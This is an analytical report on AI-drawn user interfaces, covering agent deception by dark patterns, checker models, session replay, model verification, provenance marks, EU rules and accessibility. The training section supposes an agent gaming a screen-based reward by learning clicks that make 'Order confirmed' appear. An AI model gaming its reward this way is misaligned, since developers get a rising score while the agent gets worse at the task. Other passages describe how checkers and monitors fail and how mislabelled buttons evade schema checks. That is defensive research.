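Pairing GPT-5 with a person gives about 17% by the same calculation, so a human supervisor has much the same blind spots. These figures describe agents and people who were busy with a task, so a checker whose only job is to look for traps might do better.

A shared model family or shared training data could raise the correlation further, though the evidence is indirect. *DecepEval* (2026), a study of how often models deceive, found that Claude Sonnet 5 and Opus 5 behaved very similarly, while the older Haiku 4.5 from the same family did not. Choosing a different supplier does not guarantee a lower correlation, since models from five companies all tended to choose the option that matched the trap in the chart experiment.

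Yet Wang and colleagues found in their work on permissions that a checker can help even when it is the same model as the agent. In their method, the agent lists the options on the page as text and proposes one. A second copy of the model, the checker, receives the user's instruction, the list and the proposal, but not the screenshot. If the two disagree, both reconsider, and if they still disagree, the checker's choice is final. On the pages where agents had chosen correctly 12% to 40% of the time, this method raised accuracy to between 96% and 100%.

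The checker avoided most of these errors because it never saw the highlighting and preselection that had caused them. When one of the Qwen models only rechecked its own choice, it got 40% right on these pages, compared with 96% under the full method. Giving the checker different information therefore seems more important than giving it a different name. The method still depends on the agent's list, and if the agent leaves out an option or describes it wrongly, the checker will be misled too. The test pages also described their permissions accurately, which a hallucinated control would not.

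Other checkers look at the same pixels as the agent. Zhang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Click That*, built one called DUDE that receives the screenshot, the task and the position of the proposed click, and decides whether to allow it. It needs no page code, so it could work on a model-rendered interface. In one test, the same small model, UI-TARS-1.5-7B, served as both agent and checker, and the checker also used written lessons from earlier failures. Deception caused failures in 1.5% of tasks, down from 23.5%, and success rose from 43.5% to 58.0%. With a smaller checker from the Qwen family, such failures fell to zero, but success dropped to 35.5%, apparently because the checker blocked too many good clicks.

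This result did not carry over well. When Yang and colleagues tried a version of DUDE on *TrickyArena*, dark patterns worked 34.1% of the time, slightly more often than the 29.5% with no defence. The guardrail from *DECEPTICON* barely helped, lowering the rate to 27.3%. A checker that has learned one set of tricks may not recognise others.

Yang and colleagues' own system, Veer, did much better, at 4.5%. It predicts what the next click will cause and compares that with what the user authorised, rather than looking for suspicious designs. If the shop has slipped a warranty into the cart, clicking "Checkout" is the right step but would include an item the user didn't authorise, so Veer removes the warranty first and confirms that it has gone. Nobody has to list every trick in advance for this approach to work.

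Veer and the other checkers, however, rely on what they can observe through the browser. If a model-rendered cart shows one coat while the operator's system holds a coat and a warranty, the agent and the checker will both correctly read "one coat" on the screen. The checker, like a human customer, would need to see the pending order or the back end's record to discover the warranty.

### Training agents inside generated interfaces

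Runway suggests that generated interfaces could help train better computer-use agents. Alaluf and colleagues argue that agents learn the particular layouts they trained on and then struggle with slightly different ones, such as a second hotel website. Solaris could give them constantly changing interfaces to practise on, including layouts that nobody has built. On this view, an agent that had practised on thousands of different booking pages would have to learn how booking works rather than where one site puts its buttons.

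The idea is reasonable, but the paper doesn't test it. Its experiments measure how well language models can rebuild a screenshot in code and whether people prefer Solaris to coded interfaces, and none of them trains an agent. Part of the motivation also looks out of date. Alaluf and colleagues write that even the best language models struggle with basic tasks such as ordering groceries, but in *CAVEAT*'s general store, GPT-5.6-Sol bought the best product in every attempt when the steering was off. It had trouble when the store steered it in the store's own interest, and more variety in layout would not necessarily help with that.

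The main risk is that an agent learns from controls that don't behave like real ones. Windows in NeuralOS sometimes closed without a click, so an agent could learn to skip the click, which would fail on any real desktop. The apps that models simulated in *GUI-CC* often failed to stay consistent with what the user had done, so an agent might also learn that saved notes tend to vanish and start saving everything twice.

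Scoring the agent is harder still. Reinforcement learning rewards an agent for success, which a program can check in an ordinary test shop by looking up whether the right order exists. A purely generated shop has no order records, so the reward would have to come from the screen. An agent rewarded whenever "Order confirmed" appeared would learn whatever actions made the model draw those words. It might discover, for example, that double-clicking an empty part of the page often works, and its training score would then rise while it got worse at shopping.

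Developers could avoid much of this by keeping the orders, prices and stock in ordinary software and using the generator only to vary the appearance. They would still have to check that the picture matched the records, because training would otherwise penalize an agent for correctly reading a wrongly drawn price. They would also have to test the finished agent on real websites, since a high score on generated ones could mean it had learned the generator's mistakes.

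The same arrangement could give agents practice at resisting manipulation. Li, Epperson and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-27B on examples of careful shopping, in which the agent establishes what the user wants before browsing and checks its decision before buying. With software that enforced those steps, the share of best purchases rose from 4.2% before training to 22.9% after. A generator could draw the same fake countdown in many styles, so that an agent couldn't just memorise one. But someone would have to know which countdowns were fake, and in a generated shop nobody can tell that from the picture alone.

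## Session records and proof of origin

Suppose a customer buys a coat for €85 from an online clothing store whose screens a model draws, and sends it back three weeks later. She says the checkout screen showed a promise of a full refund within 30 days. The operator says its limit is 14 days and that no such promise appeared. The payment system recorded the €85 and the warehouse recorded the return, but neither record includes the text of the checkout screen.

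She may have a screenshot, but an image model could have made it in seconds. The operator may have a recording, but she has just as much reason to doubt that. A sampling audit could estimate how often the store promises 30 days, but it couldn't show whether the store did so that evening. Settling the matter would take a record of this session that neither side could have altered, or a mark on the picture that shows where it came from.

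### Keeping the pictures or keeping the recipe

The obvious solution is to save every frame. The alternative is replay, in which the operator saves only what the model would need to draw the frames again. In Zhuge and colleagues' description of the loop, the next picture is a random draw. Computers make their random numbers from a seed, however, and the seed determines all the numbers that follow. With the seed fixed, the draw becomes an ordinary function:

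xₜ₊₁ = g(hₜ, εₜ)

Here hₜ is the latent state and εₜ stands for the random numbers that the seed supplies at step t. In principle, anyone with the exact model version, the starting picture and state, the operator's instructions, every input in order, and the seed can rerun the session and see the same screens.

A system made of several models needs more than one seed. *Rethinking Visual Provenance* (2026) treats image creation as a graph in which each step has its own randomness. Solaris has at least two such steps, because one model writes the instructions and another draws.

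The table gives rough sizes for one hour at 1280 × 720 pixels and 24 frames a second, or 86,400 frames.

| What the operator keeps | Assumption | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Every frame, uncompressed | 3 bytes per pixel | 239 GB |
| Every frame, as compressed video | 2.5 megabits per second | 1.1 GB |
| A lossless picture each time the screen settles | 300 pictures of 0.5 MB | 150 MB |
| A replay recipe | 15 input reports a second at 20 bytes each, plus the starting picture and text | About 2 MB |
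| A hash of every frame | 32 bytes each | 2.8 MB |

Most operators can afford to store compressed video. At two cents per gigabyte per month, a million hours would cost about $22,500 a month, and the recipes for the same sessions would cost about $40. But a recipe is useless without the model. NeuralOS would take up about 5 GB at two bytes per parameter, which is cheap to store, but the operator would have to preserve every version it had used, along with the software and chips to run it.

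Video compression discards fine detail, including small print. An operator could keep ordinary video of the whole session and also save a lossless picture of each screen on which the customer agreed to something.

The last row of the table deals with trust. A hash can't recreate a frame, but it can show whether a frame that someone produces later is the original. The operator can also chain the hashes:

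cₜ = hash(cₜ₋₁, xₜ, uₜ)

Each value in the chain depends on the current picture xₜ, the current input uₜ and the previous value. If the store sends the latest value to the customer's device every few seconds, it can't later swap the checkout screen without changing every value from that point on, and the customer would still have the originals. The chain can't restore frames that the operator deletes, but the customer could show that a record once existed.

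### Why a replay can come out differently

Replay depends on the computer repeating a calculation exactly. The chips that run these models do that only if nothing else about the run changes. The chip rounds each intermediate result, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 gives 100, because each 0.4 is lost in rounding, while 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) gives 101. A busy server groups several customers' requests into a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions.

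In *Reproducible by Seed?*, Conde, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave six image generators the same prompt and seed, once alone and once inside a batch, and scored the similarity of the two results, with 1 meaning identical. HiDream-O1 drew the same picture both times at two of the three levels of numerical precision, but averaged about 0.69 at the third. At standard precision, Emu3.5 averaged 0.58 and Janus-Pro 0.26.

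Most of the changed pictures were as plausible as the originals. But Qwen-Image drew a scoreboard correctly when it generated the image alone, and with wrong or corrupted digits when it generated the image in a batch. The same kind of error could change "14 days" to "30 days" on a screen.

Whenever Conde and colleagues repeated a run under identical conditions, the picture was identical to the last bit. In the tests that varied the other requests in the batch, the picture did not change as long as the batch size stayed the same. An operator who logs the batch size and the type of chip may therefore be able to replay a single picture exactly. An interface is harder to replay because each frame feeds into the next, so a tiny difference at frame 1,000 can grow over another 85,400 frames.

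Replay looks much less promising for outsiders. In *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), the company TokenRhythm Technologies sent identical requests, including the seed, to six commercial video models twice, about three hours apart. None of the 18 pairs of clips reached a similarity of 0.90, and the highest score was 0.876. The requests went through a reseller, so the models' makers might be able to reproduce clips more closely. A customer checking an operator's replay would be in the same position as TokenRhythm.

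Engineers have partial remedies for language models. *EigenAI* (2026) recommends using only one type of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) gets identical results on three types of chip from a model's linear layers, which do most of the arithmetic. Conde and colleagues know of no equivalent fix that anyone has evaluated for image generators.

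Because of these problems, a replay is stronger evidence for the customer than for the operator. If it produces "Full refund within 30 days", it strongly supports the customer, since a rounding error is unlikely to invent the exact sentence she described, but a replay that produces "14 days" proves little because it may have diverged. The frame hashes would remove that doubt. If the replayed frames match every stored hash up to and including the checkout screen, the operator has shown what it sent. A mismatch at frame 1,000 shows that the replay is unreliable from that point on.

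### Memory that the log leaves out

A replay can also fail because the model has changed. If the store's model learns from customers' clicks, the version that drew the checkout screen may no longer exist when the customer complains three weeks later. Zhuge and colleagues propose a "run/update contract" to prevent such silent changes. Under this contract, running the system uses its existing abilities without changing its future behaviour. Any change to that behaviour is an update, which someone has to make explicitly through a programming interface.

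Under the contract, designers must decide what persists between tasks, what counts as an update, and what evidence others can replay, compare or roll back. In the store's case, remembering that a customer wears size 12 could be ordinary session state. Learning that customers buy more when refund terms are vague would be an update and should leave a dated entry that an investigator can find. Zhuge and colleagues present the contract as a requirement for mature systems, and their prototypes don't meet it.

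Even a fixed model may draw on memory that no one thought to log. Park, Yoon and Lim (2026), in *Transfiver*, a proposed design for AI systems with editable memory, set out a way to test for this. Let S(H) be the state that the system has saved after a history H. If two histories leave the same saved state, nothing that happens next should reveal which one occurred:

S(H) = S(H′) ⟹ Law(F(H, c)) = Law(F(H′, c)) for every continuation c

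"Law" means the probability distribution of the system's future behaviour F. If the two distributions differ, the system must be keeping some information outside the saved state.

To run the test, an auditor saves the model and its state, loads them into a fresh process, and gives the original and the copy the same next input and the same random numbers. Suppose the auditor does this just before the checkout screen. If the original store draws "30 days" and the restored copy draws "14 days", something outside the saved state affected the screen, perhaps a cache of earlier screens or a customer profile in another database.

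A pass is weaker evidence than a failure, because a profile that affects only the checkout screen would not show up in a test on the page of coats. The auditor therefore has to try many continuations. The copy also has to run on the same type of chip and with the same batch size, or rounding differences will look like hidden memory.

Park and colleagues tested the idea on 44 conversations in which a user had replaced an old fact with a new one. After saving and reloading, the system showed the same view of its memory all 44 times. The outdated fact came back on the next turn in 31 cases when they only left it out of the prompt, but never when they retired it in the saved state. The test used text memories in a small system whose saved state still lacks parts of the design, such as where each fact came from.

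No one appears to have run the test on a model-rendered interface. NeuralOS would be a good candidate because its memory has a fixed size and its code is public. The saved states would also help in disputes. An operator that stored one every minute could replay only the disputed minute, so rounding errors would have far less time to build up.

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on AI agents that keep information between sessions. These works focus more on storing and finding that information than on governing or recovering it, and Ding and colleagues call rollback "the rarest capability".

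### Checking which model produced an output

The operator might produce a replay from a different model, perhaps a newer one that always states the refund terms correctly. The customer or a court would then want proof that the model the operator named drew the original screen. The best methods for proving this apply to text.

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, have a verifier run a trusted copy of the model with the same seed as the provider. For each token, the copy adds seeded random noise g, multiplied by the temperature T, to the model's score ℓ for each candidate, and picks the highest total. If the provider reported token t* and the copy picks t̂, the gap between them is

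δ = (ℓ[t̂] + T·g[t̂]) − (ℓ[t*] + T·g[t*])

The gap is zero when the tokens match, as they do more than 98% of the time with an honest provider. Rounding differences produce some small gaps, while a wrong model produces more and larger ones. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and raises an alarm if the average exceeds a threshold set from honest runs.

Karvonen and colleagues measured detection at a false alarm rate of 1%. With 300 tokens, they could almost perfectly distinguish a provider that had secretly compressed the model to 4 bits per parameter from an honest one. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model running on a mixture of chips, the method could not reliably detect a small increase in sampling temperature. A variant that compares the model's internal activations needs two tokens to detect the 4-bit compression, but the provider has to save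 a fingerprint of those activations during the session.

The text method would provide little evidence about the refund sentence, which is only a few tokens long. It could be useful for Solaris's written instructions, because a language model produces much more of that text over a session, but it would not verify the pictures. The verifier would need the language model's weights, so if the model is private, an appointed auditor would have to do the checking.

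A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof offers a stronger guarantee. It can show that a computation was correct without revealing the model, but it is far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that needs 803 seconds to prove a single pass through a language model with 13 billion parameters. If every frame took one such pass, proving an hour of video at 24 frames per second would take 803 days.

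In *FARE*, Yao and Juarez (2026) train a detector for still images on 100,000 pictures from an approved generator, then test whether a new picture fits. They recommend a threshold that wrongly rejects 1% of genuine pictures. At that rate, an hour of video from an honest operator would produce about 860 false alarms. They suggest combining several pictures when a stricter threshold is needed. The method also treats any undeclared change to the generator as a violation, and it needs the provider's cooperation at the start.

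TokenRhythm tried to identify commercial video models from their output. A classifier based on file packaging and encoding told six models apart with 83.9% accuracy. After the team re-encoded all the files the same way, accuracy fell to 45.3%, compared with 16.7% for guessing. Classifiers based on the picture could often distinguish different companies' models, but did barely better than chance on two versions of Alibaba's Wan 3.0. The team decided that only a trusted signature was reliable enough to support an accusation. None of these methods can confirm that a stated model drew a particular stretch of video, and confirming this for a live interface would be harder still.

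### What the record reveals about the customer

A replay recipe is the smallest record, but it can be the most intrusive because it contains every key the customer pressed. That includes her password, which a video of the session would hide because a password field normally shows dots. Deleting the password keystrokes would protect the customer but break the replay, because the model needs them to draw the next frame. Blacking out an address in a saved frame causes a similar problem, since the frame no longer matches its hash. An operator could avoid this by hashing small tiles of each frame separately and blacking out whole tiles.

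EU data protection law requires companies to collect no more personal data than they need and to keep it no longer than necessary. A store that kept full recordings of every session for ten years would struggle to justify the practice. Keeping the checkout screens until the deadline for claims has passed, and the rest of the session for a few weeks, would be easier to defend. The same law gives the customer a right to a copy of her personal data, so she could ask for her session record without filing a lawsuit.

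The operator could also encrypt each recording with a key that only the customer or an independent body holds, and so store the sessions without being able to watch them. However, a customer who held the only key could refuse to open a recording that contradicted her account.

### How a content credential signs a picture

If the picture itself carried reliable proof of where it came from, the customer could keep her own evidence. The main standard for this comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. For a checkout screen, its content credentials would work roughly as follows:

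1. The operator's software writes a set of statements about the picture, such as which tool made it and when.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it, which ties the statements to this exact file.
3. It signs the statements and the hash with a private key.
4. It attaches all of this to the file as a "manifest", together with a certificate that names the owner of the key.
5. The customer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and checks whether an authority it trusts issued the certificate.

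If the customer changed "14" to "30" in the signed file, the hash would no longer match. TokenRhythm tested its own verification software against 18 attacks, including altered bytes, forged signers and manifests copied from other clips, and the software rejected them all.

Checking the certificate is as important as checking the signature, because anyone can create a key and sign with it. In TokenRhythm's sample, 18 of 19 commercial video models attached some kind of origin data, but only ByteDance's BytePlus signed claims that identified the exact version a buyer had ordered. Those claims passed verification on all 187 clips from the three versions TokenRhythm tested most. xAI's Grok clips each came with a newly made certificate authority labelled "LOCAL USE ONLY", so a stranger has no reason to trust it. The signature on the one clip from Runway's Gen-4.5, the model Solaris derives from,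 failed validation.

Recent versions of the C2PA standard also cover live video. The sender cuts the stream into segments and signs each one with a link to the previous segment, so a viewer's software can detect missing or out-of-order segments. To save effort, a full credential at the start can authorise a temporary key that signs the rest. Broadcast segments often last a few seconds, which is too long for an interface that has to respond within half a second. Signing every frame separately would add only about 5.5 MB an hour at 64 bytes per signature, but the customer's software would also have to check and store the signatures.

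The credentials that TokenRhythm inspected would have two serious gaps in the refund dispute. The signer, not an independent timestamp service, supplies the time in BytePlus's manifests, so an operator with the same arrangement could draw a new checkout screen today and date it three weeks ago. The manifests also don't link a clip to the request that produced it, so a genuine signed screen reading "14 days" might have come from another customer's session. A credential for an interface would need an outside timestamp, a session number and the frame's position in the session.

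### Watermarks, screenshots and forged marks

A customer who wants evidence will probably take a screenshot, which creates a new file without the manifest. Ordinary processing can also remove the manifest. TokenRhythm repackaged and re-encoded up to three clips per company, and none of the C2PA manifests survived, even when the team set the software to copy the metadata. The simpler labels required by a Chinese standard were also lost by default, but they survived when the software explicitly copied them. A missing credential is therefore little evidence that a file is fake.

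A watermark such as Google's SynthID slightly changes a picture's pixels in a pattern that people can't see, and a specially trained detector looks for the pattern later. *Image Generation Models* (2026) describes another method, in which developers retrain the part of an image generator that produces the final pixels so that every picture contains a fixed signature. The watermark then adds no drawing time, which would suit an interface that draws 24 frames a second.

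The detector can tolerate some damage. Suppose the signature has 48 bits and the detector requires 41 of them to match. The chance that an unmarked picture would pass by accident, if its bits were random, is

Σ C(48, k) / 2⁴⁸, summed from k = 41 to 48

or about one in three million. Seven bits can therefore go wrong after a screenshot and recompression without much risk of false detections.

That tolerance makes a watermark poor evidence of what the screen showed. If the customer changed "14" to "30" in a watermarked screenshot, the mark in the rest of the picture would probably survive, and the detector would still attribute the picture to the store's model. A signature would fail verification after the same edit, but it would also fail after a harmless recompression.

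An operator could combine watermarks with signed records by storing a session number in the watermark's bits. An investigator could then use the number in the customer's screenshot to find the signed original in the operator's records and compare the sentences in the two. This would work only if the operator had kept the original and the number could be recovered correctly, which takes some spare bits for error correction.

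Forgery is a problem for both kinds of mark. TokenRhythm cites research in which attackers removed a watermark by having another model redraw the picture. Yao and Juarez point out that a provider who controls a watermark can add it to the output of any generator, so the mark doesn't prove which model the provider used. A model that draws the interface can use a simpler method and draw a "Verified" badge as easily as a button. The customer should trust such a badge only if it appears in the browser's own frame.

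No one seems to have published a test of how well credentials or watermarks survive on generated interfaces. Screens may be harder to watermark than photographs because their large areas of plain colour make any change easier to see.

### What Article 50 of the AI Act requires

Article 50 of the EU AI Act sets several duties that could apply to an interface drawn by a model. Providers of systems that interact directly with people must make sure users know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. Under Article 50(2), providers of systems that generate synthetic audio, images, video or text must mark the output in a machine-readable form, so that software can detect it as artificial. Anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial.

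These duties took effect on August 2, 2026. An amendment extended the deadline for the marking duty to December 2 for systems already on the market, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). AKOS, the Slovenian regulator, notes in *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the extension did not cover the other duties. Both dates have passed. The extension could have covered Flipbook, which appeared in April, but not Solaris, which Runway announced on August 31.

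The Commission published a final code of practice on marking and labelling in June. It is voluntary, but Jones Day's *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice* (2026) expects it to become an important reference point for showing compliance. Guidelines followed in July, and they don't bind the courts, according to William Fry's *Time Running Out as AI Transparency Guidelines Published*. But breaching the duties themselves can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

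On a plain reading, the marking duty seems to cover a model-rendered interface, because its frames are synthetic images and the article has no exception for interface images. The interface also responds directly to a person, so the duty to inform users probably applies too. William Fry's summary of the guidelines mentions systems that are "partly interactive and partly generative", so one product can evidently have both duties. It is less clear whether the marking duty covers Google's prototype, because its model writes HTML, which may or may not count as text content.

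The deepfake rule would apply in fewer cases. The act defines a deepfake as generated or manipulated content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. A generated screen that copied a real bank's app could fit that definition. A store's generated screen that showed its own coats in the wrong colour might also fit, though regulators would be unlikely to start with such cases.

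None of this would settle the refund dispute. Article 50 would require the store to mark the checkout screen as AI-generated, but neither side denies that it was. It doesn't require the operator to keep a copy of the screen, identify the session or sign the words displayed.

### A valid signature on a false screen

Suppose an operator voluntarily gives a customer a signed frame with an independent timestamp and her session number, and the frame reads "Full refund within 30 days". The signature proves that someone with the operator's key signed that screen, but not that the store has a 30-day refund policy. The model could have invented the sentence, and the signing software would still have signed the frame because it signs every frame automatically.

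A customer misled by a company's software might win a claim against the company. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whose claim for a reduced fare rested on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. In a case like that, the customer needs proof of who made the false statement. Such proof is much less useful to a driver about to follow a signed engine diagram, who needs to know whether the labels are right.

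## Adding a structure that can be checked

Software can't easily check the labels on a generated engine diagram, because the picture contains nothing to compare them with. One remedy is to add some of the structure that model-rendered interfaces lack, such as a list of the on-screen controls with their names and functions. Runway left that structure out deliberately, for reasons worth considering.

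### What Runway thinks code loses

Alaluf and colleagues argue against intermediate representations for two reasons. Translating a design into code discards visual detail, and developers have to define every behaviour before anyone uses the software, which makes the finished product "a lossy compression of the space of possible interactions". In one of their examples, a user clicks on a cat and then paints its fur onto whatever they click next, which a catalogue of ready-made controls probably wouldn't support.

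In a test of the visual argument, language models tried to rebuild 30 interfaces in code, each from a single screenshot. The interfaces ranged from plain web pages to image-heavy designs and natural images. The examples on Runway's blog, which include a photograph of a kitchen, show attempts by GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. One measure compared the original and rebuilt pictures position by position. The other matched each region of the original with the most similar region anywhere in the rebuilt version, so an element could move without counting as lost. Every model lost information, and the losses were greatest for natural images.

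I would expect that result, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the one Runway draws. A web page that needs a photograph of a kitchen includes the image file rather than describing the kitchen in code. The test therefore measures how well a language model can redraw a picture, not what a designer who has the original file would lose. Solaris starts from the picture, so it loses nothing in the first frame, but the test did not examine its later frames. Both measures cover only appearance. A rebuilt page would score almost the same on either if it showed €58 instead of €85, and no higher if all its buttons worked.

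The user study is a more direct comparison. Solaris and a coded interface by Claude Opus 5 started from the same image and received the same request. Across 30 such examples, 250 people made nearly 7,500 judgments about which result was better.

| Question | Solaris | Coded interface | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which better follows the instruction? | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Which behaves more naturally within the scene? | 72% | 21% | 7% |

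(Some of the figures on the blog are a percentage point lower.)

These large margins are good evidence that generated pixels do some things better than code. But the 7,500 judgments all cover the same 30 examples, so they are weak evidence of how other examples would turn out. The two requests that Runway published also suit a video model. One is for anything the user clicks to lift off and float upward. The other is for the camera to pan from a lighthouse balcony to the waves below, which a web page built around one picture can hardly do.

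No one in the study was asked to read small print, complete a purchase that the researchers could compare with an order record, or use a screen reader. The study therefore doesn't show whether Solaris would work well for the tasks in which people most need to check what they see. Even if Runway is right that code makes a poorer showroom, it doesn't follow that a checkout page should do without code.

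### What a catalogue of approved components can check

Google designed A2UI (Agent-to-User Interface) on the opposite assumption, that a model should have no more freedom than it needs. The model sends a description of an interface as data, and the receiving application draws it with components its developers have already approved. The web company Vercel offers a similar system, json-render. InfoQ's *Vercel Releases JSON-Render* (2026) explains that developers list the permitted components and actions, and the model's output has to stay within that list.

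In A2UI's format, a cancel button could look like this:

```json
[
  {
    "id": "cancel_button",
    "component": "Button",
    "child": "cancel_label",
    "action": {"event": {"name": "cancelSubscription"}}
  },
  {
    "id": "cancel_label",
    "component": "Text",
    "text": "Cancel subscription"
  }
]
```

The first entry specifies a button from the catalogue, refers to its label and names the event that a click will trigger. The second contains the label. Software can check both entries against a schema, a set of rules about which components exist and what kind of value each property accepts. Under A2UI's *v1.0 Protocol Specification* (2025), a validator can also check that "cancel_label" exists. Some functions, such as opening a web address, run only if the user has just clicked something, so the model can't trigger them itself.

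A schema can also depend on the current data. *shinygenui* (Xiao, 2026) describes a tool for the programming language R that can limit a chart's columns to those in the current dataset. If the model invents a column, the software rejects the request and returns an error message so the model can try again. A store could similarly restrict a "product" field to coats it has in stock. The tool also records each successful change and can rebuild the interface later without the model, which avoids most of the problems with replaying pixels.

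Mantis' *Composer generative UI* describes a system that limits each view to 32 elements and four actions, so a reviewer could read one in a minute. No action accepts a web address.

None of these checks covers meaning. If the model changed the label above to "Keep subscription" and left the action unchanged, the description would still pass, because the schema requires only that the label be text. In *AegisUI*, Uddin and Hajira (2026) studied this problem with 4,000 artificial interface descriptions. They corrupted 1,000 of them in ways that still passed the schema, for example by putting the label "View invoice" on a button that deletes the user's account.

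Uddin and Hajira then trained software to spot the corrupted descriptions. The best detector caught 148 of the 200 in the test set and raised 3 false alarms on 600 clean ones. That false alarm rate, 0.5%, would still mean about 5,000 reviews for every million clean screens. Buttons with swapped labels were the hardest to catch, partly because the detector summarised each description as a whole. One of its measures divided the number of suspicious label-action pairs by the number of components, so one bad button among 20 components scored only 0.05. Checking every button separately would probably work better, and they plan to try that.

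Google Cloud claims that an agent can't inject code or steal credentials through an A2UI component, because the agent sends only data. The claim is convincing for code but too strong for credentials. Some of Uddin and Hajira's attacks added password and credit card fields to an ordinary form using only permitted components. Their attacks used a different format, but an agent can also request a password through an approved text field in A2UI.

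The simplest way to protect important controls is to stop the model from choosing their labels. Developers could add a "CancelSubscription" component with a fixed label and action, so that the model could decide whether to show it but could not rename it.

### A rule that pixels fail

Catalogues work for interfaces made of components. For an interface that a model draws as pixels, accessibility offers a practical test of whether a proposed structure is good enough. Rule 4.1.2 of the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), the main international standard for accessible websites, requires that software be able to read the name and role of every control, read and change any value that the user can change, and be notified when something changes.

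A page might open with the box for a $4 care plan already ticked. To pass the accessibility rule, a screen reader must be able to identify it as a checkbox, read its name ("Add care plan"), detect that it is ticked, and untick it. A stream of frames provides none of this. The rule was written for disabled people, but an auditor or a computer-use agent needs the same information.

Many conventional apps also have incomplete accessibility trees. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read*, examined the trees in two collections of Android screens that researchers use to train agents. In the newer collection, from 2024, 57% of the elements that needed a written description had one. For input controls such as text fields and checkboxes, the figure was 27%, or 31% if hint text counts as a name. These are lower bounds, because some of the images may have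 been decorative, but they show that it would be unfair to hold a model-rendered interface to the standard of a perfect tree. There are roughly three ways to give a model-rendered interface a tree.

### Writing the page before drawing it

A model can write code and have a browser draw the picture from it. This gives up most of what Runway wants, but the browser derives the accessibility tree from the same code as the display. According to *The Accessibility Capability Boundary* (2026), the tree will be accurate if the generated HTML uses the proper elements and correct attributes. Models can fail to meet this condition by building buttons out of generic containers, as careless developers do.

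Generated code can improve on the original page. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) describes a browser extension that used GPT-4o to rewrite shopping pages for screen readers. Fifteen screen reader users rated a text-only version of a page from the marketplace Mercari 5.0 out of 5, and the original 3.14. The median task time fell from about 130 seconds to about 25. But rewriting a page took one to five minutes, so the extension saved time only on pages rewritten in advance.

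It also once dropped a link to an extended warranty from an Amazon page. The rewritten pages were on average 96.3% similar in meaning to the originals, and the team set a minimum of 90%, but a page can score that high with an important link missing. For example, a page without "Cancel subscription" could be 99% similar to one with it. Ryskeldiev suggests naming the elements that a model must preserve, such as the price, so that software can check each one.

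### Describing the picture while drawing it

A system could instead keep the free-form pixels and produce a description alongside them. The description would give each control's name, role, state and position on the screen, and the operator's page would pass these to the browser as invisible elements. A screen reader could then announce "Pay €50, button" and click on the right spot. If the description also covered changes, the interface could meet rule 4.1.2 without any visible code.

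No one appears to have published such a system for a model-rendered interface. Solaris's language model would be a natural place to add one, since it already keeps track of the session and could write a list of controls along with its prompts. Wes Bos's repainted web pages come close, though there the description exists before the picture does.

The difficulty is that the description and the picture can disagree. Let D be the set of controls in the description and V the set that a person can see. An operator needs D = V, and a mismatch can go either way:

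- **D ∖ V**, controls in the description that are not visible. A screen reader announces "Cancel subscription", but the renderer has left the button out or drawn it too faintly.
- **V ∖ D**, visible controls with no entry in the description. The renderer has painted an extra "Gift wrap" button that no function stands behind.

Software could look for missing controls by reading the text at each listed position and comparing it with the listed name. This is fairly easy because the checker has the expected text and its position. Finding extra controls is harder because the checker has to search the whole picture. *Tactile* (2026), which describes a tool for computer-use agents, lists as future work stronger checks of this kind, comparing accessibility data, recognised text and the visible screen. It also notes that text recognition fails on low contrast, unusual fonts, animations and icon-only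 controls. Such a checker would therefore be especially likely to misread a faint "No thanks" link, although an operator could treat an unreadable control as a failure in itself.

The screen can be wrong even when the description and the picture match perfectly. If the language model mistakenly treated the customer's order as being for two coats, it could put two coats in both.

### Reading the controls back from the pixels

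The remaining approach needs no help from the operator. A vision model looks at the finished screen and works out which controls it contains. Gurbuz, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *ScreenParse*, trained models for this on about 694,000 screenshots of web pages, with labels for 55 types of element. Their main measure is

PageIoU = |P ∩ G| / |P ∪ G|

where P is the set of pixels inside the boxes that the model draws around elements, and G is the set inside the correct boxes. A score of 1 means that the two cover exactly the same area. A stricter version also requires the right type of element.

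| Model | Web pages, area | Web pages, area and type | Other software, area | Other software, area and type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenVLM, the team's own model | 0.606 | 0.197 | 0.251 | 0.043 |
| RT-DETRv2, trained on the same data | 0.600 | 0.172 | 0.388 | 0.059 |
| OmniParser V2, trained on the same data | 0.503 | 0.141 | 0.398 | 0.061 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, without that training | 0.294 | Not reported | 0.060 | 0.010 |

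The drop from 0.606 to 0.197 weakens the case for a rule about names and roles, because the stricter score is the one that also checks the role. These scores count area, however, so a large panel with the wrong type lowers them far more than a small button with the wrong type, and 0.197 doesn't mean that ScreenVLM recognised a fifth of the buttons. Gurbuz and colleagues also tested only small, open models, and a frontier model would probably do considerably better.

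*Screen2AX* (Muryn, Sumyk and colleagues, 2025) rebuilds whole accessibility trees from screenshots of Mac applications. One model finds the elements, another describes them, and a third groups them. The result reached an F1 score of 77%, a measure that combines the share of elements found with the share of findings that are correct. If errors were spread evenly over an average Mac screen of 192 elements, about 44 would be missing or wrong. Even so, agents performed 2.2 times better with these trees than with those the applications supplied, which suggests that the supplied trees were poor.

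Muryn and colleagues merged checkboxes and radio buttons into the general category "button" because they are not always easy to tell apart. A screen reader relying on that category would announce the care plan's checkbox as a button, and the user might never learn that it was ticked.

Wrong names can do more harm than missing ones. A blind user who hears "unlabelled button" knows that something is missing and can ask for help, but if a model misreads "Confirm order" as "Cancel order", the user has no reason to doubt the name they hear.

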